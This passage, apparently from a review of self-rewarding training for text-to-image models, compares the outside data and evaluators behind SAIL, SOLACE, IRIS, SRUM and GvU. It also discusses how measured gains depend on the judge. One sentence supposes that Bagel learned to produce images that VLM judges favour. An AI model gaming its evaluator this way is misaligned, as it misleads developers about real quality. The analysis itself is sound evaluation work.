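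SAIL's implicit reward became less accurate once training no longer included the human-labelled pairs. JarvisEvo, a photo-editing agent that scores its own work, also did better when it kept learning from labelled edits. A self-reward always applies to the generator's latest images, but without new labels it cannot learn how people would judge them.

### Which evaluators confirmed the gains

Methods that train without a separate evaluator still use one in testing. The table lists the external inputs each method used and how its developers measured the results.

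| Method | Outside information during training | Main evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 50,000 human pairs, new prompts | PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, aesthetic predictor |
| SOLACE | Prompts written for a lettering task | GenEval, text reader, preference models, 40 people |
| IRIS | GenEval's 553 prompts | T2I-CompBench, WISE, TIIF-Bench |
| SRUM | T2I-CompBench's training prompts, segmentation model | Qwen2.5-VL, older automated measures, GenEval |
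| GvU | 50,000 prompts about objects and their arrangement | GenEval, DPG-Bench, GPT-4.1 |

Self-reward might help less with a prompt like "a quiet morning" than with the prompts used in these studies, which can carry a lot of information. Kim and Cho got their largest gains from the lettering prompts, which are long and specific, and text accuracy was one of their main tests. In SRUM, the training and test prompts come from the same benchmark.

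The size of an improvement also depends on how it is measured. SRUM raised Bagel's T2I-CompBench score by 3.9 points when Qwen2.5-VL was the judge, but by an average of about 2.2 points over the six reported categories with the older measures. On GenEval, where Bagel generated images without written reasoning, the average of the six categories rose by 0.7 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on the older measures to how poorly these handle complex prompts. That is plausible, but Bagel may also have learned to produce something that VLMs in particular score highly.

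Some of SRUM's gain came from training the model on its own images, regardless of how it scored them. On T2I-ReasonBench, a test of prompts that need reasoning, Bagel rose from 43.82 to 45.37 after ordinary training on its own images, and to 46.75 when the training also used its self-scores. The self-scores therefore contributed slightly less than half of the improvement.

In the table, only SOLACE's results include human judgements of the images. The rest rely on automated tests, which are subject to benchmark drift, so a developer who trains without an evaluator still has to keep the evaluators used for testing up to date.
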